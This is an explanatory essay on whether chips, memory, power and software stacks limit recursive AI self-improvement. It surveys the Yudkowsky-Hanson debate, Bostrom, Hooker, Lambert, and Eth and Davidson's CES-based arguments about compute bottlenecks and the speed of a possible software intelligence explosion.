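# Do hardware, software stacks and infrastructure limit AI self-improvement?

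## The question and the layers of the computing stack

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help make the next ones. AI companies already work this way in part. Their engineers hand coding, debugging and some experiments to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. The speed of the process depends partly on hardware and infrastructure, because models are trained in data centres full of chips, and the chips depend on factories, memory, cables and electricity. Progress could accelerate within months if AI systems can keep finding better algorithms for existing chips. But if each gain has to wait for more hardware, progress will be limited by how fast factories and power plants can be built, which takes years.

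Forecasts of the speed-up range widely. *When AI starts writing itself*, a September 2025 article in Transformer, reports that interviews with AI researchers point to a pace 2 to 20 times faster. It also gives the view of Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought, that capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a single year. The first figure is a rate and the second an amount, so they are not directly comparable. Davidson also co-wrote the fullest case that hardware need not prevent such a speed-up, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). It holds the stock of hardware constant and asks whether AI systems that improve AI algorithms and code could still produce faster and faster progress. This cycle is called the software-only feedback loop, and its runaway form is called a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson think an explosion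 is plausible but say they cannot be confident either way.

The answer also matters for policy. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on requiring safety tests above a certain amount of computation, and that rapid progress on existing chips would soon make such measures obsolete. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, care about the answer because they want to know whether capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, are about to grow even faster.

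Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the October RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, and that several leading companies report AI writing most of their new code. They say it is unclear how much acceleration results from this, and they know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar situation. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, as Mowshowitz (2026)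 reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Part of the evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. AISI reserves it for full automation, with no human intervention needed, whereas Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 essay, that people also use it for AI that merely makes human researchers more productive. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers of the same office routine can disagree about whether they are seeing the start of a feedback loop or just some useful tools. The broad sense works better for a question about bottlenecks, because a chip shortage can slow progress long before AI research is fully automated.

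### From electricity to training code

The computing stack is everything between electricity and a trained model. All of it supports the training run, in which thousands of chips repeatedly run a model on examples or tasks, measure how well it does and adjust the billions of numbers inside it. According to Eth and Davidson, the long first phase, pretraining, occupies large data centres for several months for the most powerful systems.

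Electricity is the bottom layer. It powers the chips and their cooling, so the supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. The chips do the arithmetic, most of which is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Memory close to each chip holds the model's numbers and the intermediate results, and if it can't deliver data as fast as the chip computes, the chip has to wait. Since no single chip can train a large model, a network carries results between thousands of them throughout the run, and one slow link can hold up the rest. Storage keeps the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model that engineers use to restart after a fault.

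All of that has to be manufactured or built. A new chip design takes years to go from first plans to mass production, and a chip factory or power plant takes years to build. Switches and disks take less time.

Every layer above the hardware is code. The operating system divides a machine's chips, memory and files among programs. A compiler translates researchers' code into instructions that the chip can execute. Libraries supply ready-made routines, including kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. The training code, at the top, specifies the model's design, its learning rule and the order of its training data. This top layer can be changed quickly. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026), a post on a developer's personal blog, informally estimates that a team with AI help can write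 scripts, generate test configurations and debug failures in hours instead of days. Changing a compiler or an operating system takes more care, since every program above depends on it, but unlike making a new chip, it doesn't require a factory.

Some layers of the computing stack include both parts that AI can rewrite and parts that somebody must manufacture. An AI system can help design a chip, for example, but the design speeds up nothing until a factory has made the chip. A network consists of cables, switches and the rules for routing traffic, and only the rules can change overnight.

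Hardware utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak computation that a workload actually uses, shows how closely software and hardware are connected. If better kernels raise a training run's utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent, the company gets a quarter more computation from the same chips, much as if it had added a quarter more chips. These gains are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent.

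### What counts as software

Eth and Davidson count "basically everything other than raw computer hardware" as software. Their examples come mostly from the top of the stack: model architectures, training algorithms, methods for getting good data, prompting, and scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it use tools or work in a team with other models). But libraries, compilers and operating systems also count as software under this definition. A slow compiler or a buggy library may well be a bottleneck for AI research, but it would not necessarily hold back a software-only loop for long, because the AI systems in the loop could rewrite it.

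There are some signs that AI systems can improve the software used to train them. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that models often train successfully despite mistakes throughout their training software, and proposes that AI systems find and fix those mistakes to make training faster. Google DeepMind has said that one of its models improved the efficiency of its own training process, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. The LessWrong post is a proposal and the DeepMind claim is a company's statement about its own product, so neither is evidence of how much time such repairs save overall. They do suggest that faulty software is a different kind of limit from a shortage of power plants, because AI systems may be able to fix the software themselves.

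The gains from better algorithms are easier to quantify. Training compute is the computation used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. OpenAI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

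Eth and Davidson themselves raise a problem with these figures. Researchers made all of those gains while their hardware supply was growing, and some of the best ideas may be scale-dependent advances, meaning algorithmic improvements that help more as training compute grows. If many of them are, a company with a fixed stock of chips could not expect to keep making discoveries at the old rate.

### One idea on its way to a finished model

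An AI agent might work on a research idea such as a change to how a language model determines which earlier words are relevant to the next one. The agent searches the literature, drafts the proposal and writes the code, all of which uses inference compute, the computation spent on running an existing model. The agent, or the researcher in charge of it, then trains a few small models with the change and a few without it, and compares them. These trial runs use experimental compute. If the change helps, larger trials test whether the benefit survives at greater size.

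The extent to which hardware limits AI self-improvement depends partly on how large the experiments must be. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, and Eth and Davidson take this as a sign that automated researchers could learn a good deal from small experiments. But this is one favourable case in which a known method was scaled up, and the effects of a new idea at larger scale may be harder to predict.

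If the idea survives, the company builds it into its next large training run, which uses training compute for months. The work then returns to inference compute, which runs copies of the finished model to answer customers and to serve as the agents that propose the next round of ideas.

All three uses draw on much the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that a company with enough computing power to train a leading model could afterwards use it to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, foresees the effective workforce of each leading laboratory growing from thousands to hundreds of thousands in this way. But the first systems able to do the whole job might need to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson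 estimate that ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. And while a chip is running an agent, it is not testing the agent's ideas. Outsiders cannot see how companies divide their chips between these uses. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments.

The value of adding many AI researchers without adding chips depends on how well research labour can substitute for experimental compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like bakers and ovens, since a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, like gas and electric heating. If research labour and experimental compute are complements, a million extra agents on a fixed stock of chips would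 soon add very little. Compute would then be a bottleneck, meaning an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs raises output little or not at all.

### Four claims that people run together

"Compute is a bottleneck" can mean at least four things: that the computing stack matters to progress, that it slows progress, that it caps progress, or that it prevents self-sustaining acceleration. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept some and reject others.

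Both sides agree that the stack matters. Eth and Davidson, who argue for the power of software, describe GPT-3 as basically a larger GPT-2. They attribute its ability to write working code and hold a conversation mainly to the additional computation OpenAI used to train it.

There is also wide agreement that the stack slows progress. When AI speeds up the coding, O’Shei argues, the waiting moves to the hardware and to the checking of results, since every idea still needs cluster time, power and clean data. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* makes a similar point about coding, data preparation, experiment tracking and the management of compute, where relief at a single bottleneck brings only incremental change. AISI's leadership, in a letter to the British prime minister that Inc. Russia summarised, named a shortage of computing power as something that could slow progress,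 next to a shortage of new training data and the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results. (The last two lie outside the computing stack, so plentiful chips would not remove them.)

A laboratory that gave up a large share of its chips might not slow down much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability needs multiplicatively more compute. If every step took ten times the compute of the one before, a laboratory that lost half its chips would fall back by about a third of a step.

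A cap is a stronger limit, a level that AI cannot pass on a given stock of hardware, however good the software becomes. Eth and Davidson accept that a cap presumably exists, but see no good reason for it to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research. They argue that humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, presumably not the cleverest possible. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves the height of the cap unknown. If the cap is high enough, an explosion could still happen below it.

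Forecasters disagree mostly about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or hardware. This requires each doubling of software capability to take less time than the last. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which each doubling takes longer, with successive doublings needing roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but capability still rises about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Hardware could therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow very fast progress for a year.

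Evidence that something would delay an intelligence explosion can also be mistaken for evidence that it would prevent one. Eth and Davidson conclude that months-long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each gain in algorithmic efficiency to shorten the runs. If runs took two months and algorithms became 30 times more efficient, developers could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model, then do the same with the next gain. Eth and Davidson grant that such shortcuts might fail.

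Naam reaches the opposite conclusion. He estimates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This estimate covers the loop as a whole, so it does not identify hardware as the cause of the shortfall. He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology.

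## Early arguments that self-improvement depends on more than the AI's own design

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

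The weak step in this argument is from designing better machines to an intelligence explosion. A machine might design an excellent successor and then have to wait for somebody to make the parts. The premises also don't specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each round would take. Good did consider hardware. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but he still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with very many operations running at once.

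### An AI that rewrites its own algorithms

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself by changing only its own code, without new hardware. The AI uses a certain algorithm to store and retrieve its memories, and someone asks it to write a better one. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and approach the next problem with a better memory.

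Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an extremely fast rise in ability. He considered steady progress at a human pace very unlikely. In another post from the same period, he compared the loop to compound interest. If an investor spends the interest from a bond, the total received grows linearly (y = mt). If the investor reinvests the interest in more bonds, the growth rate is proportional to the current total (dy/dt = my), so the total grows exponentially.

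In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky gave an example of a self-improving process whose gains level off. Their blog posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can also process its own code. Suppose that this makes it 20 per cent faster, and that the extra speed lets it find a fifth as much improvement again. The total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never passes 25. Yudkowsky used the letter k, as physicists do for nuclear chain reactions, for how much further improvement each improvement produces. Here k is 0.2, so the total approaches 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25 per cent. The process keeps going only if k stays at 1 or more.

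EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, had already run into this problem. It worked with rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements to itself led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own explanation, which had led him to his next project, Cyc, and that Yudkowsky should say what was wrong with that explanation. EURISKO shows that a program needs more than access to its own rules to keep improving itself, but it doesn't show which missing ingredient mattered most.

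Self-improvement could also lead to something between stagnation and a runaway rise in capability ("FOOM"). Chess programs gain a roughly constant number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. If capability in general works like that, a process that keeps doubling its resources will produce steady progress, even when its own output makes the doublings possible. The chip industry has long used its own output in this way, since engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one. Faster chips directly speed up the next design if the engineers are waiting for the software to finish, but help much less if they are short of ideas or waiting for a factory. A later mathematical treatment, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), adds another intermediate case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite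 time.

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument also fits today's AI systems poorly. Most of a language model's abilities lie in the numbers set during training, which neither a person nor an AI can rewrite the way a programmer rewrites a memory routine. An AI that invents a better learning method will usually have to wait for a new training run to benefit from it. It can still change the code around the model, or the kernels that run it, without retraining, so the argument applies most directly to those parts.

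### Tools that improve tools

Hanson doubted that a single mind or a small team could keep enough of the improvement process to itself. He made the point with an imaginary company, UberTool. In his terms, one kind of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, as when compilers help programmers write chip-design software, which helps engineers design chips, which run compilers faster. UberTool finds a set of tools that aid each other in short, strong circles. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

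Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. He led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Hanson called this close to ideal conditions for an UberTool. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made its members radically productive, even at improving those tools.

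Hanson attributed the failure to the way tools improve. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. A closed team therefore falls behind everyone else even if its big ideas are right. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would be an exception. He also reposted parts of a 1999 essay in which he accused futurists of a general bias towards self-sufficiency. He argued that they picture space colonies, factories and AI programs that make nearly everything they need, when wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour.

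Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, for two reasons. The first was that computers helped with only a small part of the thinking. A word processor, for example, does not help with the less visible work of finding good arguments. If fighting the typewriter takes up only a tenth as much of a writer's work as someone assumed, a productivity gain they expected to be 20 per cent would be 2 per cent. The second reason was that Engelbart's team produced very little of the progress it used. If a team creates 1 per cent of that progress itself, making the team 50 per cent better raises the total by only half a per cent. He thought the case would be different for a mind that could take over more and more of the world's intellectual work.

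Hanson was not satisfied and asked why only changes to a mind's own architecture should count as recursive, when so many inventions make further inventions easier. The disagreement continues in competing definitions of recursive self-improvement, which METR said in July 2026 had caused a lot of confusion.

On hardware, however, the two men were closer than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart, however good his software, would still have depended on Intel for chips and on the electric company for power. Engelbart could not have improved the chips or made the electricity cheaper while others supplied them, and building his own factory and power station would have been very expensive. Yudkowsky added that he did not think Engelbart would have taken off even with both. He also pointed out that self-sufficiency comes in degrees, since a machine might make 99 per cent of itself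 and still need an expensive computer chip. His most dramatic scenarios therefore included molecular nanotechnology, tiny factories that could build things atom by atom, including solar cells for their own power. In the computing industry of 2008, by contrast, a 50 per cent improvement in the laboratory had little immediate effect, because selling it meant building a new factory.

He saw manufacturing as one obstacle among others, and not always the main one. Faster factories would not remove the need for engineering. He noted that people already control every bit in a computer, but making the bits do something useful still takes an enormous amount of engineering.

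Engelbart's team lost its funding, its tools helped with only part of the work, and it had no control over its hardware. One case isn't enough to tell which of these mattered, so it's hard to say how much it proves. It is still evidence against the idea that good tools for making tools are enough to set off explosive improvement. But an AI agent that proposes experiments and writes the code does a larger share of the research than Engelbart's mouse did. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the human brain, which put one species far ahead of all others, but that is also a single case with many differences. Choosing between the comparisons requires knowing whether AIs that do research will be more like tools or more like new minds.

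The debate was also mostly about whether one small group could pull ahead of the world. An entire industry is in a different position from Engelbart, because it includes chip designers, factories and power companies, and AI could in principle improve each of them. Hanson's point about outside suppliers is then somewhat weaker, but the suppliers' delays remain. A round of improvement that depends on a factory takes at least as long as the factory needs.

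The analogies are useful for identifying quantities that someone would have to measure, such as the share of the work that AI can take over and the size of the next gain that each gain makes possible. But comparisons with mice and brains cannot provide these values for AI research in 2026.

### Spare hardware and the ideas that suit it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, the rate of progress stays the same. A shortage of chips or of good ideas would count as high recalcitrance. The formula mainly separates the amount of effort from the difficulty of the task, and it does not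 give a value for either.

Bostrom also explained how hardware might stop being an obstacle for a while. If the decisive software idea comes late, the world may already have enough computers to run a huge number of copies of the new AI at high speed. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky had similarly said in 2008 that AI had an overhang of hardware that people did not understand how to use.

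An overhang delays the hardware limit but does not remove it. Once AI systems have filled the spare machines, they need more machines or better software. The size of the overhang also depends on how efficient the first capable systems are. If they think as slowly as Eth and Davidson say they might, there will be little overhang.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks, the basis of today's language models. Researchers had the central training method by the 1980s, but the networks took off only around 2012, when people ran them on graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the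 same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Her argument matters for an AI that searches for better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, because it will mostly find algorithms that those chips run well. An idea that needs a different kind of memory or pattern of communication may look useless in every trial, and the AI may drop it. Software causes part of this problem. If an idea fails only because no library supports it, the AI can write the library, but an idea that needs a new chip has to wait for one.

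Computer Go shows that good ideas can also make better use of ordinary hardware. For years the strongest Go programs gained little from faster machines because they relied on hand-written rules. Then a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible games and compares the results, let programs use extra computing power to play better. Hooker's examples and this one establish that hardware and algorithms depend on each other, but they can't show how many good ideas remain for today's chips. The record is also one-sided, since nobody can count the ideas that failed for lack of suitable hardware and were then forgotten.

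### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on training language models, makes a recent form of the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that models have become central to making new models but denies that a fast takeoff follows. He writes that a takeoff requires the self-improvement loop to be closed, to bring a bigger improvement with each generation, and to lose no efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break these assumptions and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

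AI agents are best at narrow tasks with a single score, which is one source of friction. They can lower a model's error on a test set, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert says that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model's behaviour, is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially when they must avoid making anything else worse. He also recalls the excitement, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for model designs, but says it never changed his job. The analogy with AutoML has the same weakness as the one with Engelbart's mouse, because AutoML systems searched among options that people had defined, while today's agents can write new code. Lambert grants that language models will do more than AutoML did.

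Lambert also thinks that each additional agent helps less. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which implies that if a tenth of a job cannot be divided among workers, adding workers can never make the whole job more than ten times faster. In AI research, he thinks the part that cannot be divided will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. He expects AI managers to have the same problem as human ones, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. His argument is plausible, but he does not test it, and it would be much weaker if agents could set good tasks for one another.

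His other friction is competition for money and chips inside companies. He writes that local improvements by AI may use less than a million dollars of computing a day, but companies are unlikely to give AI models billions of dollars' worth to run experiments from start to finish. This limit comes from who controls the hardware, so it could apply even in a company with plenty of chips.

In the essay, Lambert treats the computing stack mainly as something that AI improves. AI can help engineers set up complex infrastructure and keep chips busier, and Lambert says that such gains become fixed improvements in the speed and scale of experiments. Because hardware utilisation has a ceiling, these gains raise the pace for a while and then run out. The estimated doubling of the pace at Anthropic fits this account if it happens only once, but it would also fit the early part of an explosion. The two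 cases will look different only if the next doubling comes sooner or does not come at all.

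## How a scarce input limits the speed of research

Amdahl's law, which Lambert used to argue that each additional agent helps less, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of the job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent on reading, coding and analysis and 10 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the reading, coding and analysis 100 times faster, they take 0.9 days and the project takes 10.9, which is about 9.2 times faster than before. Even if they took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so speeding up that work alone can't make the project more than 10 times faster.

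*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to science in general, where progress also depends on ten-billion-dollar telescopes, safety certificates and building factories to test ideas at full scale. If AI could speed up only 40 per cent of a project's work, the whole project could go at most 1.67 times faster, however good the AI was.

Amdahl's law keeps the amount of each kind of work fixed, which may be too strict for research. When coding and analysis take almost no time, a team can think much longer about each experiment and run fewer of them. If that halves the waiting in the example, from 10 days to 5, the limit on the speedup rises from 10 to 20. The gain depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

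### Two inputs and a maximum speed

For inputs that can partly replace each other, economists often use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used it a few months later to estimate how easily labour replaces compute. With E for experimental compute and L for research labour, human or artificial, the function is:

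R = (αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research. If E and L are measured as multiples of today's amounts, then E, L and R all equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The number ρ (rho) determines how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

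If the chips stay fixed at E = 1 while L grows, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term drops out. The pace of research, R, can then approach but never exceed α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and ρ at −1, this maximum is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would only double the pace. The maximum is 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. Capability can keep rising even though the speed of research is limited, but it rises more slowly as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

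Amdahl's law is a special case, because the two formulas are identical when ρ = −1, α = 1 − p, E = 1 and L = s.

When ρ is 0, the function becomes R = E^α × L^(1−α). The speed of research then has no maximum, but extra labour still brings diminishing returns. At α = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 32 times faster. The table below shows the formula's results as multiples of today's pace, with chips fixed and α = 0.5 in every column except the last.

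| ρ | σ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×1,000 | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no maximum | no maximum |

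Much of the dispute arises from the difference between the third column and the sixth. If a company doubled its research staff on the same chips, its research would speed up by 38 per cent if ρ were −0.4, by 40 per cent if it were −0.2 and by 41 per cent if it were 0. Nobody can measure the pace of research that finely. With unlimited labour, however, research could reach at most 5.7 times its original pace if ρ were −0.4 and 32 times if it were −0.2, and would have no maximum if it were 0. Ordinary business data can therefore look much the same whether chips would soon stop an intelligence explosion or never stop one.

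The same difficulty affects a cheap survey that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Research managers would say how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help to estimate α, but would reveal ρ only if the managers had implausibly good judgement. Asking about a thousand times as many researchers would distinguish between values of ρ far better, but perhaps no one could answer that question.

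Davidson sets α at 0.5 throughout, which favours the software-only feedback loop if the true weight on compute is higher. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies minimise their costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1 per cent. If another million dollars of chips bought more progress than another million dollars of salaries, a company would move money from salaries to chips until both bought the same amount. At today's levels of E and L, the elasticity for compute is α. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes between 59 and 75 per cent of research spending, with a central figure of 67 per cent.

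With α at two-thirds, the maximum speed-up at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. Even at ρ = 0, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up research only tenfold. But the spending shares are rough, and a company that cannot hire all the researchers it wants may be spending more on chips than the rule implies. Cunningham and colleagues add that even when companies fail to minimise their costs, the shares reflect what they believe about the value of each input.

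Letting L go to infinity also ignores the chips that AI agents use, which could otherwise run experiments. If a company gives half of its experimental compute to its agents, E falls to 0.5, and the maximum speed also halves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a paper on when AI can take over from human researchers, leaves the division of chips among these uses to future research. It also says that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour.

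### Davidson's replies to the objection

Davidson first presents the argument against his own view. Machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take compute. AI researchers could waste less compute, but once they have made every experiment as useful as possible, adding more researchers achieves little. Progress would then slow from the high speed it had reached, because each new idea takes more experiments as the easy ones run out, and a fixed stock of chips cannot supply them.

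Researchers at Epoch AI had quantified this objection using an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was not sure how they had reached that figure, but his own reconstruction gives a maximum speed of about 6 times today's. The economic estimates of ρ he had heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

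Davidson doubts that such estimates carry over to AI research. The studies behind them often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. Most also look at short periods, and longer studies tend to find that inputs replace each other more easily. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that, given time, people invent new ways of producing things that make better use of whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work like this in days or weeks.

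These are good reasons to doubt that the maximum is 6, but they do not show that it is higher. A factory that reorganises production can buy different machines, while a company with a fixed stock of chips can only use those chips differently. The company would also need to find out which new way is best, and that may take experiments too.

Davidson adds that the economic studies count workers but don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. However, L can represent ability and speed as well as the number of workers, and the maximum holds however large L becomes. Greater ability helps get around the limit only if it makes each experiment more informative, so that it works like extra compute.

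AI researchers could well do that. Davidson expects them to come up with better ideas, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the computing stack. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. After thinking through these options and discussing them with AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gets this range by putting his judgement about the maximum speed into the formula, not by measuring ρ. A reader who expects less from better experimental design would get a lower ρ by the same method, and Davidson says a sceptic could reasonably do this.

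*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue for a high maximum. It compares a normal AI company with SlowCorp, which has a much weaker research workforce, and AutomatedCorp, which has 200,000 AI researchers as good as the best human and 50 times faster. Many people would expect SlowCorp to progress far more slowly than the normal company. It argues that they should then expect AutomatedCorp to progress faster than the normal company by at least a similar factor, roughly 10, and gives a best guess of about 20.

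The comparison assumes that gaining labour helps about as much as losing it hurts, which is not true when inputs are complements. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, cutting labour to a thousandth would make research about 200 times slower, while multiplying it by a thousand would make it only 4.9 times faster. SlowCorp would probably leave many of its chips idle, whereas teams at real companies already compete for theirs. The thought experiment does give some reason to doubt a very low maximum, since it would be a coincidence if extra ability stopped helping just above the level of today's researchers.

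Researchers can also get more out of their chips by making experiments smaller. If a trial with a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run were as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful trials. Whitfill and Wu include such a factor in their model and point out that, as long as it stays constant, it doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. A constant factor raises the pace only once, so to keep relieving the shortage, researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller trials relative to the models they want to build.

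There is some historical evidence against this. A University of Chicago team, whose work appears in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from small versions. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The reverse can also happen. Ho thinks that training models to reason might have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, although it became very important for larger models. A search that relied on small trials alone could therefore pick bad ideas and discard good ones. But this evidence comes from human research, and better researchers might extrapolate more accurately from small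 trials.

Davidson's last reply is that AI can improve by several routes and needs only one that doesn't depend on compute-heavy experiments. In the production function, the scarcest input limits total output. But if AI researchers can choose between better data, better scaffolding and better experimental design, he argues, progress should depend on the most productive of these routes. Ho considers data a real possibility, because AI systems might improve quickly just by building better reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks on which a model practises and receives a score.

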